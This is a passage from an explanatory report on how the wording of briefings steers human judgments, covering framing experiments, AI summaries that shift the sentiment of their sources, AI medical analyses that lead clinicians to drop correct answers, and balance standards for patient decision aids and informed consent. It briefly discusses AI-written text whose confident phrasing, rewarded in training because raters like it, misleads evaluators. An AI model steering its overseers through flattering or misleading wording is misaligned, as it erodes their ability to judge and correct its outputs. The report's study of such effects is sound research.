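| Lung cancer, Milan, second experiment, running totals | Surgery | 64.4% | 22.2% | 42 |
| Lung cancer, Milan, second experiment, separate counts | Surgery | 73.3% | 71.1% | 2 |

A third experiment, with 430 people who all read about deaths, supports the same conclusion. Of those who read running totals, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% of those who read separate counts. Those who read running totals were also more likely to say the numbers were wrong (51.8%, compared with 11.4%).

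Much of the effect in Milan was therefore a misunderstanding, which clearer writing can fix. Clear writing may not remove the effect entirely, though. With about 45 students in each group, the 95% interval for the last row of the table runs from roughly 16 points in one direction to 21 in the other, so an effect as large as the 17 points of 1982 is still possible.

All of these experiments also measured preferences, which have no correct answer. The effect may be smaller when evaluators judge whether a sentence about strawberries is accurate, because they can check the wording against the facts. But evaluators who don't know enough to check have little besides the wording to base their judgment on.

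### When the wording is itself evidence

Readers can have good reason to respond to wording. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that people choose their words for reasons, which a listener can often infer. They call two descriptions information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no information relevant to the decision, and logically equivalent descriptions can fail this test.

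The argument applies Bayes' rule. If speakers are more likely to use wording A when some condition holds than when it does not, the condition is more likely after wording A than after wording B. Suppose half the people who write briefings believe the claim they are checking and half doubt it. The believers write "nine of the ten sources support the claim" 80% of the time and "one of the ten does not" 20% of the time. The doubters write the first version 40% of the time and the second 60%. A rater who reads "one of the ten does not" should put the chance that the author doubts the claim at 60 in 80, or 75%. After the other version, the chance is 40 in 120, or 33%. The rater is right to react differently to the two versions, even though both report the same count of sources.

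Speakers seem to choose their words this way. In the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie give the example of a research team with a fixed record of successes and failures. People are more likely to quote its success rate if the team is generally impressive and its failure rate if it isn't. Sher and McKenzie consider leakage well supported for descriptions of a single proportion, such as "75% lean" or "25% fat" for minced beef. They leave open how far it explains choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the disease problem.

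Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested whether readers draw such inferences. In their first experiment, 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys do equally well at mathematics. Half read that girls do "just as well as" boys, and half read the reverse. Both versions claim equality, but the group named second sounds like the standard that the other has reached. Participants then had to choose which sex was naturally more skilled and could not answer "neither".

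Afterwards, participants had to copy out the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among the 29% who did not pick one of these sentences, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did pick one, the figures were 51% and 29%. People who scored higher on a separate test of reading between the lines were more likely to favour whichever group was the standard, which suggests the effect comes from understanding language well. But readers can also reject what they infer. In a second experiment, which included groups with no reputation for mathematics either way, noticing the sentences reduced the effect only when there was a stereotype to reject.

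Whether an evaluator should react to a briefing's wording therefore depends on who wrote it and why. An expert who has read all ten sources and chooses to mention the one that disagrees may know that it is the best. But in most framing experiments, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it is reasonable but wrong to infer that the wording reflects what the writer knows. An AI-written briefing can mislead in a similar way. If training has rewarded the phrases that raters like, a confident phrase partly reflects those preferences, and a rater who treats it as an expert's considered choice will give it too much weight. This counts as steering under the definition used here, even though every word is true.

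Leaking the author's opinion through wording is a problem even when that opinion is good. If an organiser withholds the fact-checker's verdict so that raters will judge for themselves, the phrasing of the evidence may still reveal it.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in their book *Nudge* (2008), argue that people who arrange choices for others cannot avoid influencing them. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and the order affects what people take. The same reasoning seems to rule out neutral briefings:

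1. Every briefing selects, orders and words its contents.
2. Each of those choices moves some verdicts.
3. A neutral briefing would move none.

It follows that no briefing is neutral.

It is hard to deny that whoever writes a briefing must choose what to include, how to order it and how to word it. *Framing Effects and Rationality* (Sher and McKenzie, 2008) observes that every statement has endless logical equivalents. A cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full, so the writer has to pick one description. Giving raters no briefing doesn't avoid the problem, because they then see only the chatbot's own wording, such as "a significant portion". A bare list of links leaves out the comments, but someone still has to choose and order the links.

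Experiments suggest that some wording choices move verdicts and others may not. The gap between the survival and death versions was 42 points with running totals, but only 2 points with separate counts, which could easily be chance. Nobody has shown that every choice of words noticeably shifts the average verdict. Any change of wording would probably alter at least one evaluator's verdict, but that evaluator might also have answered differently on reading the same page twice.

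The argument fails mainly because it requires a neutral briefing to shift no verdicts. Such a briefing would be useless, and the bridge's plaque shifts nearly all verdicts without being biased. A better requirement is that the briefing treat both possible verdicts equally, which means that the author would have used the same rules for choosing, ordering and wording if the evidence had pointed the other way. The rule "Quote the highest figure you can find" fails this test because it helps any sentence that says a food is rich in vitamins, whether or not the sentence is true. "Give the full range of figures from reputable sources" passes because the direction in which it shifts verdicts depends on the evidence.

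Even a briefing that treats verdicts equally may steer evaluators. In prospect theory, losses weigh more than equal gains. If bad news about an answer similarly weighs more than good news, an evenly worded briefing would still make evaluators too strict. Someone also has to decide which verdicts to treat equally. If evaluators can choose "Accurate", "Inaccurate" or "Cannot tell", a briefing that argues evenly for the first two may lead them to neglect the third.

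These objections show that an author can't establish neutrality by following a rule, even one that looks fair. But some briefings can still be better than others. Even if perfect neutrality is out of reach, a gap of 2 points is much better than a gap of 42. The organisers can measure how two versions affect discrimination and criterion, and keep the better one.

### How AI summaries change their sources

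AI systems now write many of the summaries that evaluators might read, and these do not always keep the tone of the original. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four large language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics (*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, 2025). Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then classified each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

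That figure is an average over four models and two kinds of text, with results ranging from 14.5% to 34.5%. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "neutral". At most 4% of summaries switched between positive and negative for any combination of model and text type. Some of the changes may be classifier errors, or even improvements. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and low price, complains about its storage and decides to return it. The classifier marked the review as neutral and the summary, which keeps the decision to return the tablet, as negative. A reader who wanted to know if the customer was satisfied might well prefer the summary.

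The changes did not all go in the same direction. For the Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. But Quan and Shen, in *Soft Deception by Design*, found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for poor hotels and hotels with few reviews. Holtz, in *Information Disclosure and AI*, objected that one dataset and one model could not support a general claim, and the Amazon results support that objection.

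The direction matters because a constant one would mainly shift evaluators' criterion, while changes in both directions would mainly damage their discrimination.

The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), covers more models, raises the average to 26.42% and adds a test with people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, though the university describes it as "32% more likely". The researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes in tone, so the test shows that a distorted summary can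 affect decisions, but not how often an ordinary one does. Most of the models in the study were small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026.

In the earlier version of the study, telling one model to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment had little effect. Its rate went from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews. Making the model less likely to use negative words cut the rate on reviews to 13.6%, but raised the share of summaries that leaned too heavily on the beginning of the review from 7.0% to 18.4%.

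### An experiment with medical questions

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful effects of wording in a more demanding task. In their study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience gave 939 answers to questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each participant answered alone, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and could then change the answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

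On average across the eight models, 2.81% of answers changed from right to wrong, ranging from none for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small open model. This average understates the risk to people who already had the right answer, because it is a share of all answers, including those that were wrong from the start. Participants abandoned 10.3% of their initially correct answers when the model was wrong and 5.6% when the model was right.

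Cheng and colleagues attribute these changes partly to rhetoric. In one question, about a patient with earwax who reported hearing well, a participant gave up the correct answer after the AI mentioned that the wax might be contributing to "undiagnosed hearing loss". The participant's explanation fits loss aversion, the tendency to give possible losses extra weight. But the AI had also added a medical suggestion that was not in the question, so the wording and the content changed together. This problem recurs throughout the human study, because when a participant follows a model's wrong recommendation, the recommendation is enough to explain the mistake. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without an AI analysis, so some of the changes may only be second thoughts.

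To separate information from presentation, Cheng and colleagues define the value lost through presentation as

value lost = R* − R

R is the average payoff people get after reading the AI's text, and R* is the payoff an ideally rational reader would get from the same text. If R₀ is the payoff without any text, the AI's information could have raised people's payoff by R* − R₀, and it raised it by R − R₀.

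With one point for each correct answer, the human study gives an R₀ of 0.457 and an R of 0.575. R* is unknown, but the models' answers were right in 65% of cases, so a participant who copied them would have scored 0.65. An ideal reader would do at least as well, so the loss, R* − R, is at least 0.075. Presentation may not account for all of this loss, because a participant who distrusts computers or skips half the analysis also scores below the ideal, whatever the wording.

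A cleaner measure would compare two wordings of the same information. If neither wording conveys anything extra, R* is the same for both and cancels out. The difference between the two values of R is then the effect of the wording, and it can be measured without knowing what an ideal reader would do.

Cheng and colleagues ran a test that held the information fixed, but with simulated decision-makers in place of people. They took a common pool of facts from one model's analysis and had a model rewrite it in neutral language. The eight models then presented these facts in their own words. DeepSeek-V3.1 read their versions in two roles, once told to reason by Bayes' rule and once told to show common human biases. The two roles differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point when reading the five larger models' versions, but the biased reader did worse by about 3 to 6 points with the three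 small models' versions.

This is weak evidence about people. The biased reader was instructed to be biased, and wording hardly affected its responses. In a separate check on 60 problems, an AI annotator found the targeted bias in 91% of the biased reader's responses to neutral text and in 92% to 94% of its responses to text written to provoke that bias. The larger models' good results may therefore mean that their wording is harmless, or only that the simulated reader responded too little to wording to reveal the harm.

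### What careful wording can fix

The simplest remedy is to give both versions of a figure, as in "90 of 100 patients survive and 10 die". Readers then don't have to convert one version into the other, which Tversky and Kahneman found people do not do unprompted. Giving both also reduces leakage, because an author who always does so reveals little through the choice of wording. But one version still has to come first, and some people answer the two versions of the disease problem differently even when they see both.

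Giving every figure in the same form is less satisfactory. If every patient reads only survival rates, their choices will be consistent with one another, but they will all have read the version that favours surgery. Doctors who seek informed consent face the same difficulty.

Absolute numbers with a common denominator help readers compare. Readers can see almost at once that 4 in 100 is less than 5 in 100, but it takes some effort when the same figures are written as "1 in 25" and "10 in 200". The counts should also not overlap, according to the experiments in Milan. The original wording there already used whole numbers out of 100, but it gave them as running totals, and half the people who read it thought the figures were wrong.

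Avoiding evaluative adjectives is risky because strong words can carry information. In one of their published neutral rewrites, Cheng and colleagues changed "a perfect match for Gilbert Syndrome" to "consistent with Gilbert syndrome". This removes a flourish but also weakens the claim, since symptoms can be consistent with many diseases. In another, they changed "pathognomonic" to "characteristic". A pathognomonic sign settles the diagnosis by itself, whereas a characteristic one is merely typical. If the original word was correct, the neutral version omits the most useful fact in the sentence. It is safer to replace a strong word with the evidence for it than with a weaker word.

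The strawberry page offers a chance to try these remedies. In substance, its reasoning on the second claim was:

> Adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg, so strawberries are a good source.

Deleting "so strawberries are a good source" removes the evaluative phrase and the hint about the verdict. It barely helps, because a rater who sees only 58.8 mg against a need of 40 mg will reach the same conclusion unaided. A fairer version has to restore the missing evidence:

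> Adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day. A US Department of Agriculture database gives 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries, or 147% of that need. A scientific article on berries gives 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, or 13% to 125%.

Both sources now use the same denominator, and a rater can see that they disagree, since 58.8 mg is above the article's range. The rewrite leaves out the article's description of the content as highly variable because the range already shows this.

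Every figure still depends on the choice of a 100 g portion. A rater who imagines a 50 g handful should halve all the percentages. Using 100 g for every food favors foods that people eat in small amounts, such as parsley, even though it looks like equal treatment. A typical serving of each food would be a fairer basis for judging what counts as "a significant portion".

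## Balance and disclosure in decision aids and informed consent

Doctors often have to explain technical matters to people who must then decide for themselves, and medicine has written standards for doing this fairly. Its nearest equivalent to a briefing is the patient decision aid, a pamphlet, video or website for someone choosing between treatments or considering a screening test. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a 2024 review of the trials, explains that an aid states the decision, sets out each option's benefits and harms, and helps patients work out which matter most to them. It supplements a conversation with a doctor rather than replacing it.

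The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), which date from 2006, are criteria for developing and appraising patient decision aids. They require balance, but the people who maintain them have had trouble defining it.

### What the standards mean by balance

The first IPDAS chapter on balance, from 2005, implied that balanced information does not inadvertently persuade anyone to accept or reject an option. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar and colleagues, 2013) argues that this gives developers an aim but doesn't tell them what to write. Abhyankar and colleagues reviewed 40 articles, only 12 of which defined balance, and defined it as "complete and unbiased presentation" in both content and format. An aid is complete if it covers every relevant option, sometimes including doing nothing, and every aspect of each. It is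 unbiased if it gives equal weight to positive and negative information and presents both without value judgements.

The current definition comes from Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*. It asks for:

- a presentation that is objective, complete, salient, transparent, evidence-informed and unbiased
- text and visual material about the medical condition as well as all relevant options
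- the features, benefits, harms and procedures of those options
- no favouring of one option over another
- a form that lets readers focus on the important elements and process them

These requirements can conflict. Suppose that, for every 100 people who take a drug, it prevents a stroke in 20, gives one a mild rash and has no other effects. An accurate account will make most readers want the drug, and it is unclear whether that counts as favouring it. *Balancing the Presentation of Information and Options* (Stalmeier, Volk and colleagues, 2012) describes several answers from the literature. Some researchers wanted equal emphasis on positive and negative information, which would give the rash as much space as the strokes. Others wanted the information to have no influence on how many people choose an option, but even a bare table of the figures would influence that.

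A third group wanted equal weight for equally important information. This is the most sensible of the three views, and it comes closest to applying the same rules whichever way the evidence points. But someone has to decide what is important, and decision aids can leave that judgement to the patient. A photographic model, for example, may mind a rash more than most people do.

### How developers produce and measure balance

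The best-studied method is a side-by-side display, with options in columns and consequences in rows. Some displays give numbers, such as how many people in 100 experience each outcome, and others give reasons for and against in words. Developers also try to describe all options in equal detail. *Balancing obligations* (Xafis, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2014) describes a British booklet for parents of critically ill babies that gives half a page each to continuing intensive care, stopping it and moving to palliative care.

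Outsiders can catch what the author misses. *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) encourages developers to include clinical experts and people who have faced the decision. It also favours authors who stand to gain nothing from the patient's choice, and an evaluation showing that undecided patients found the information balanced. Undecided readers are useful because someone who has settled on surgery may take any mention of its harms as an attack.

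Developers usually measure a decision aid's balance by asking users. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies with at least ten respondents, and all ten relied on users' opinions. Most used a five-point scale on which people rated how balanced the aid was or how far it leaned towards one option.

| Subject of the aid | Respondents | Called it balanced | Side-by-side display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer screening | 106 | 16% | Unclear |
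| Bowel cancer screening | 334 | 48% | No |
| Low back pain | 239 | 56% | Unclear |
| Mammography | 117 | 57% | No |
| Prenatal testing | 38 | 71% | Yes |
| Preventing cardiovascular disease | 16 | 80% | Yes |
| Ovarian cancer | 19 | 89% | Yes |
| Prostate cancer screening | 468 | 94% | Yes |
| Prostate cancer, radiation treatment | 150 | 95% | Yes |
| Prostate cancer, second study | 153 | 96% | Yes |

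Across the studies combined, 93% of the people who saw a side-by-side display called the aid balanced, compared with 47% of the rest. This is limited evidence that the display made the difference, because displays were not randomly assigned, the aids covered different decisions, and two of the four studies in the lower group may also have used a side-by-side display.

### Whether an aid that seems balanced has no influence

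A decision aid that compares two treatments may seem perfectly fair to a reader who doesn't know that a third exists. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, drew 20 aids at random from the IPDAS list and compared each with a full tree of the possible decisions. Twelve left out some branches, and six contained logically ambiguous wording.

Format can also influence readers without their noticing. Stalmeier and colleagues describe an experiment by Ubel and others with an aid about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. People who read about the benefits first and the risks last knew more than people who read them in the opposite order. The order also changed how much they worried about side effects and how impressed they were by the drug. Neither effect appeared among people who also read contextual information designed to counter the bias. The experimenters could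 detect the influence only by comparing two versions of the aid, so rating the balance of a single version would not reveal it.

Authors are not reliable judges of their own neutrality. Xafis and colleagues cite a study of counselling about whether to resuscitate extremely premature babies, in which 67.7% of mothers thought the counsellor had recommended a treatment, but only 27% of counsellors thought they had. The two groups may have meant different things by a recommendation, but a counsellor's belief that they stayed neutral is weak evidence that the listener thought so too.

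A low balance rating does not prove bias, because readers who expect every decision to be close may call an accurate account of lopsided evidence slanted. Ratings are useful for finding passages that strike readers as unfair, but measuring influence requires data on what readers then choose.

### What decision aids do to knowledge and choices

Cochrane's review of decision aids covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care (general information or nothing), the aids raised knowledge by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. People who used them were 1.94 times as likely to perceive the risks accurately and 1.75 times as likely to choose an option that matched their informed values, though Cochrane has only moderate confidence in the second result. If 40 of every 100 patients made a well-matched choice under usual care, about 70 would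 do so with an aid (95% interval 58 to 85). Regret about the decision did not differ between the groups.

Decision aids have a more mixed effect on which option people choose. An earlier version of the review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017), found that aids reduced the number of people choosing a blood test for prostate cancer by 12% and increased the number starting new diabetes drugs by 65%, though the diabetes estimate rests on only 447 people. Aids also appeared to reduce major elective surgery by 14%, but this result had borderline statistical significance. A later, larger analysis of 58 trials, *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, found almost no overall effect on the choice of invasive treatment (risk ratio 0.97), but the effect varied with the type of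 surgery.

None of these shifts shows that an aid steered anyone. A man who learns that a blood test can lead to treatment he doesn't need has a reason to decline the test. The near-zero average for surgery doesn't show that the aids were neutral either, since opposite shifts can cancel out.

The match between patients' choices and their values is a better measure, since it depends on whether people moved in the direction that suited them. It is roughly the medical counterpart of discrimination in evaluators. But if researchers ask patients about their values only after they have read the aid, a slanted aid could change both the values and the choice, and the two would still match.

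### What changed in 2025

For IPDAS 5.0, 202 people from 26 countries voted on proposed changes. Each change needed the support of 66% of each group voting (policy makers, patients, health professionals and researchers). The standards now have three types of criteria. A document must meet the qualifying criteria to count as a decision aid. The essential criteria reduce the risk of harmful bias, and the enhancing criteria are desirable but optional.

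Balance is essential, and the revised wording gives "neutral, unbiased, non-directive, complete" as examples of what it involves. Two new essential criteria require an aid to rest on the best available evidence and to describe how potential users helped develop it. Another essential criterion now requires a clear statement of who paid for the work.

The methods most likely to reveal or prevent imbalance are classed as enhancing, not essential. They include comparing options side by side, giving both survival and death rates, and testing the aid on undecided patients. An aid can therefore meet every essential criterion even if nobody has checked whether undecided patients find it balanced.

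The voters also moved the description of uncertainty around probabilities from the essential criteria to the enhancing ones. This would be a poor precedent for briefings, since the fact missing from the strawberry summary was a range. But the voters declined to add a criterion calling for figures to carry evaluative labels such as "good" or "high", so developers can still give the numbers alone.

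### Whether an aid should ever favour an option

The non-directive ideal is strongest in genetic counselling. Xafis and colleagues trace it to respect for patients' autonomy, the moral controversy over ending a pregnancy, and the profession's wish to distance itself from eugenics. Patients may not share a counsellor's religious or ethical values, so a recommendation presented as medical expertise can impose those values on them.

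Blumenthal-Barby, Cantor and colleagues (2013) argue in *Decision Aids* that balance should not always be the goal. Baylor College of Medicine's *'Nudge' can be ethical choice* summarises their three quite different examples.

In early prostate cancer, monitoring the tumour is a reasonable alternative to immediate surgery or radiation for some men, but many doctors barely mention it. A decision aid might give monitoring extra prominence to make up for this. That is arguably still balanced if balance is measured over everything the patient hears, not the aid alone. But the aid's author has to guess what the patient has heard, and a man whose doctor has already explained monitoring at length will hear too much about it.

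For colorectal cancer, guidelines recommend that people aged 50 to 75 have one of four screening tests. The proposed aid compares the four tests even-handedly but leaves out the option of no screening. This is openly directive, because the author has already decided that the patient should be screened. Many people decline screening, so if declining counts as a relevant option, the aid also fails the requirement to cover all relevant options.

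People who have had a blood clot in a deep vein can take warfarin tablets or inject heparin. The two are equally effective for most patients, but warfarin requires dietary restrictions and frequent blood tests, while heparin has to be injected once or twice a day. A decision aid for this choice would first ask patients what matters to them and then encourage the option that fits. Because its recommendation would vary between patients, the aid would not favour either drug in advance.

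According to Abhyankar and colleagues, defenders of balance reply that an aid can correct misconceptions in a separate section and keep its main comparison neutral. If the evidence is strong enough to justify promoting screening, the material should do so under an honest name, such as "health promotion tool", so that readers know what they are reading. Balanced presentation might also counteract existing biases by drawing attention to everything relevant, but Abhyankar and colleagues concede that nobody has shown it is enough to do so.

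*Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications* reports a survey of 89 trainee doctors and 336 members of the public about a patient with advanced cancer choosing between chemotherapy and hospice care. Both groups viewed a doctor who nudged the patient more favourably than one who did not, whether or not the patient's thinking contained an error. Their answers show that people tolerate nudges in such a case, but not whether nudges lead to better decisions.

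### False balance

Xafis and colleagues wrote a handbook for parents deciding whether to continue life support for a seriously ill child. When they reviewed it, they found that it gave more space to the reasons for stopping. They defend this by distinguishing neutrality, which means presenting alternatives without conveying a preference, from balance, which means giving each alternative the weight it deserves. The two conflict when one alternative deserves much more weight than another. For example, a neutral account of how the planets move would give astrologers as much room as astrophysicists. Critics have faulted the BBC for treating climate change and vaccine scares in a similar way.

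This usage differs from the IPDAS definition, under which a balanced aid doesn't favour an option. It also creates a problem, because the two sides disagree about "the weight it deserves". Xafis and colleagues acknowledge another problem, that whoever writes the material cannot know a particular child's circumstances. They answer partly that bias is already present, because hospitals exist to preserve life and most parents instinctively want everything done. As with prostate cancer, this defence depends on what readers believed beforehand.

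False balance can mislead people even when they have been told how many experts hold each view. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016), Koehler gave participants a complete count of the experts on a panel who took each side of various issues. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. They distinguished less clearly than the others between issues on which the experts agreed and those that divided them.

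The same thing could easily happen to evaluators. If 19 of 20 specialists accept a claim and a briefing quotes one supporter and the one dissenter, a rater who relies on the quotations will think the matter is open. Across many outputs, such briefings would mainly damage raters' ability to tell well-supported claims from weak ones.

### What a doctor must disclose

Balance concerns how to present information, but the author must first decide what to include. Informed consent law has produced three main tests for that decision.

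The oldest disclosure standard is professional practice, which requires a doctor to disclose what responsible doctors customarily disclose. Its weakness is that a whole profession may customarily say too little.

A US federal appeals court rejected that test in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with back pain, had spinal surgery without being told that it carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The next day he fell from his hospital bed and became paralysed from the waist down. The court held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider significant. US states remain divided between this test and the older one.

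The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9 to 10% chance that the baby's shoulders will become stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk. Her son's shoulders became stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court added that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by bombarding a patient with technical detail.

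The obstetrician stayed silent about the risk because she thought the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small, and she believed that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean section, which she did not consider to be in their interests. But if information would change many decisions, that is a sign that it is material. An organiser who removes a true and relevant fact from a briefing because it would push raters towards "Inaccurate" makes the same mistake.

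The tests give different results for the strawberry page. Under the professional-practice test, the page could omit the range if fact-checkers usually quote a single figure. The *Canterbury* test requires the range, because a reasonable rater deciding whether 100 g supplies "a significant portion" would want it. Under the additional part of the *Montgomery* test, if the organisers knew that a certain rater always judged by an ordinary serving, they would have to tell that rater the size of a serving, even if nobody else cared.

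Professional judgement still partly determines what patients are told. In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must explain the risks of the reasonable alternative treatments, but that professional opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable. A patient may therefore never learn of a treatment that experts left off the list of options.

### Persuasion, manipulation and framing

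Someone who has disclosed every material fact can still press for a particular decision. Faden and Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), sort influence into coercion, persuasion and manipulation. Coercion works through a threat the person cannot resist. Persuasion appeals to reasons, which the person is free to accept or reject. Manipulation covers what falls between, such as lying, withholding facts or presenting them misleadingly. They treat manipulation as a matter of degree, and some of it is so easy to resist that the decision remains substantially the person's own.

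On this account, a doctor who says "I would choose surgery, for these reasons" does not undermine consent. Xafis and colleagues add that the doctor's opinion can be material to the patient's decision. They cite research in which parents who felt that staff had left them to decide alone later struggled with whether they had made the right choice. A recommendation given with honest reasons is directive but not manipulative, and much of the dispute over decision aids fails to distinguish the two.

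Faden and Beauchamp's categories depend on the speaker's intent, which is a poor guide to whether a briefing has steered anyone. They are more useful as rules for human authors than as a measure of how a text affects its readers.

Framing is the hardest case to classify. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation has told the truth and given a reason to agree. Suppose the patient agrees but would have refused if told that 10% die. Hanna, in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (2011), asks whether this patient has given the surgeon permission. The patient did agree, which suggests so, but the fact that they would have refused after an equally informative description suggests otherwise. Hanna concludes that in such a case the patient's consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may proceed.

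If framing effects are common, that conclusion threatens much of medical consent. *Consent's Been Framed* (Chwang, 2016) takes a middle position. It argues that if ignorance can invalidate consent, framing effects can too, and that they shouldn't be dismissed as trivial. But doctors can remedy ignorance by giving patients information, and Chwang argues that they can likewise restore valid consent by eliminating the framing effect.

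How well Chwang's remedy works depends on how many people still respond to the frame afterwards, which the usual experiments can't measure. In the Milan study of lung cancer treatment, the 42-point gap with running totals means at least 42 people in 100 would have chosen differently under the other wording, if the groups were otherwise alike. With separate counts, the minimum falls to 2 in 100, but the maximum is about 56, because switches towards surgery could offset switches away from it. Researchers would have to show the same people both versions to find the true number.

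A similar problem arises with evaluators. If a rater marks a sentence "Accurate" after one wording of the evidence but would have marked it "Inaccurate" after an equivalent one, the verdict reflects the wording more than the sentence. Hanna's view suggests discarding such verdicts, and Chwang's suggests showing the rater both wordings and asking again. Asking again is less wasteful if it works, and an organiser who knows the correct answers can test whether it does.

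### What carries over to evaluators

The materiality test from informed consent also works well for briefing evaluators. A briefing should include a fact if a careful evaluator who learned it might reasonably change the verdict or feel much less sure of it. The likelihood of an error and the harm it would do both count, just as a 1% risk of paralysis can matter more than a 30% risk of a sore throat. The briefing should leave out facts that could not affect any sensible person's verdict, because they only use up attention.

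The duty to disclose interests also applies to briefing evaluators. Just as patients should know who paid for a decision aid, evaluators should know if the company that built the chatbot wrote the evidence summary. Evaluators also need a complete set of options, including a verdict such as "Cannot tell", which is equivalent to a patient's option of doing nothing.

Giving each option equal space transfers less well to briefing evaluators. Two patients with the same illness can rightly choose different treatments, so an aid that leaves both options open respects a real difference between them. But if two raters disagree about the date a bridge opened, at least one of them is wrong, and giving equal space to a clearly wrong verdict does not protect anyone's autonomy.

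Patients bear the consequences of their own choices, so they may give a remote risk whatever weight they like, or decline to hear about it. An evaluator's mistakes mostly harm other people. The organisers should therefore decide how much worse it is to accept a false sentence than to reject a true one, and an evaluator who doesn't want to read the evidence should not be doing the job.

A patient who follows a good doctor's recommendation without much thought may still get the right treatment, but an evaluator who does the same with a recommended verdict adds no check on that verdict. The argument that a recommendation is compatible with informed consent therefore does little to show that evaluators should see a recommended verdict.

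Experimenters who brief evaluators can often compare verdicts with ground truth. This is a large advantage over developers of decision aids, who rarely have such a standard, which helps to explain why they rely on asking users whether the aid seemed balanced. An organiser who has ground truth has little excuse for relying only on evaluators' impressions of the briefing.

### When evaluators judge by their own preferences

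Some evaluation tasks have no ground truth. Suppose a chatbot writes two replies to someone whose dog has died, one short and practical and the other long and warm, and the evaluator must say which they would rather receive. The evaluator's position is much like a patient's. GIN's *Strength of the recommendation* observes that family, work, beliefs and attitudes to risk can give a patient good reason to decline even a well-established treatment. An evaluator's circumstances can likewise make either reply the better one.

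Equal detail and side-by-side display suit this task better than a general recommendation, which could bias the results. Telling evaluators that most people prefer warmth, for example, would pull them towards the majority view that the organisers are supposed to be measuring. Following the less intrusive approach proposed for blood clots, the organisers could ask evaluators what they value in a reply to bad news and then point out how each reply compares on those points.

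Discrimination and criterion can't be calculated without correct answers, so a test of the briefing needs another standard. A natural one is how well evaluators' choices match their values, as long as the organisers ask about those values before anyone reads the briefing. The organisers could also ask some evaluators to choose again after seeing an equivalent wording, or the two replies in the opposite order. An evaluator whose choice reverses may have no settled preference, in which case a tie would be more accurate than either answer.

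Many tasks mix preference with fact. If the warm reply also wrongly stated that dogs never suffer from the disease, an evaluator who didn't know the claim was false might prefer that reply and would probably feel misled on finding out. The error is material, and telling the evaluator about it doesn't violate balance, even though it counts against only one of the replies. It is clearer to ask separately whether each reply is accurate and which one the evaluator prefers. The briefing on accuracy can then report whatever the evidence shows, while the briefing on preference leaves the choice open.

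## Showing evidence, explanations or verdicts

An organiser could show raters everything on the strawberry page, from the search results to the verdict and confidence score, or give them an evidence-only briefing, with the sources and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or conclusion. The full page saves raters more work, but it also shows them the AI's answer, which is sometimes wrong.

### Early experiments with AI explanations

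*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims were hard to check because people had written them from Wikipedia to fool other players in a game. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, or both. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

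On average, passages and explanations helped about equally. Workers were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% without help. They took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. But when the explanation was wrong, workers who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those with no help and 54% for those with passages. Workers who had both the passages and a wrong explanation were right 43% of the time. They spent as long on each claim as those who had only passages, so they probably did read the sources, but the wrong explanation still seems to have misled some of them.

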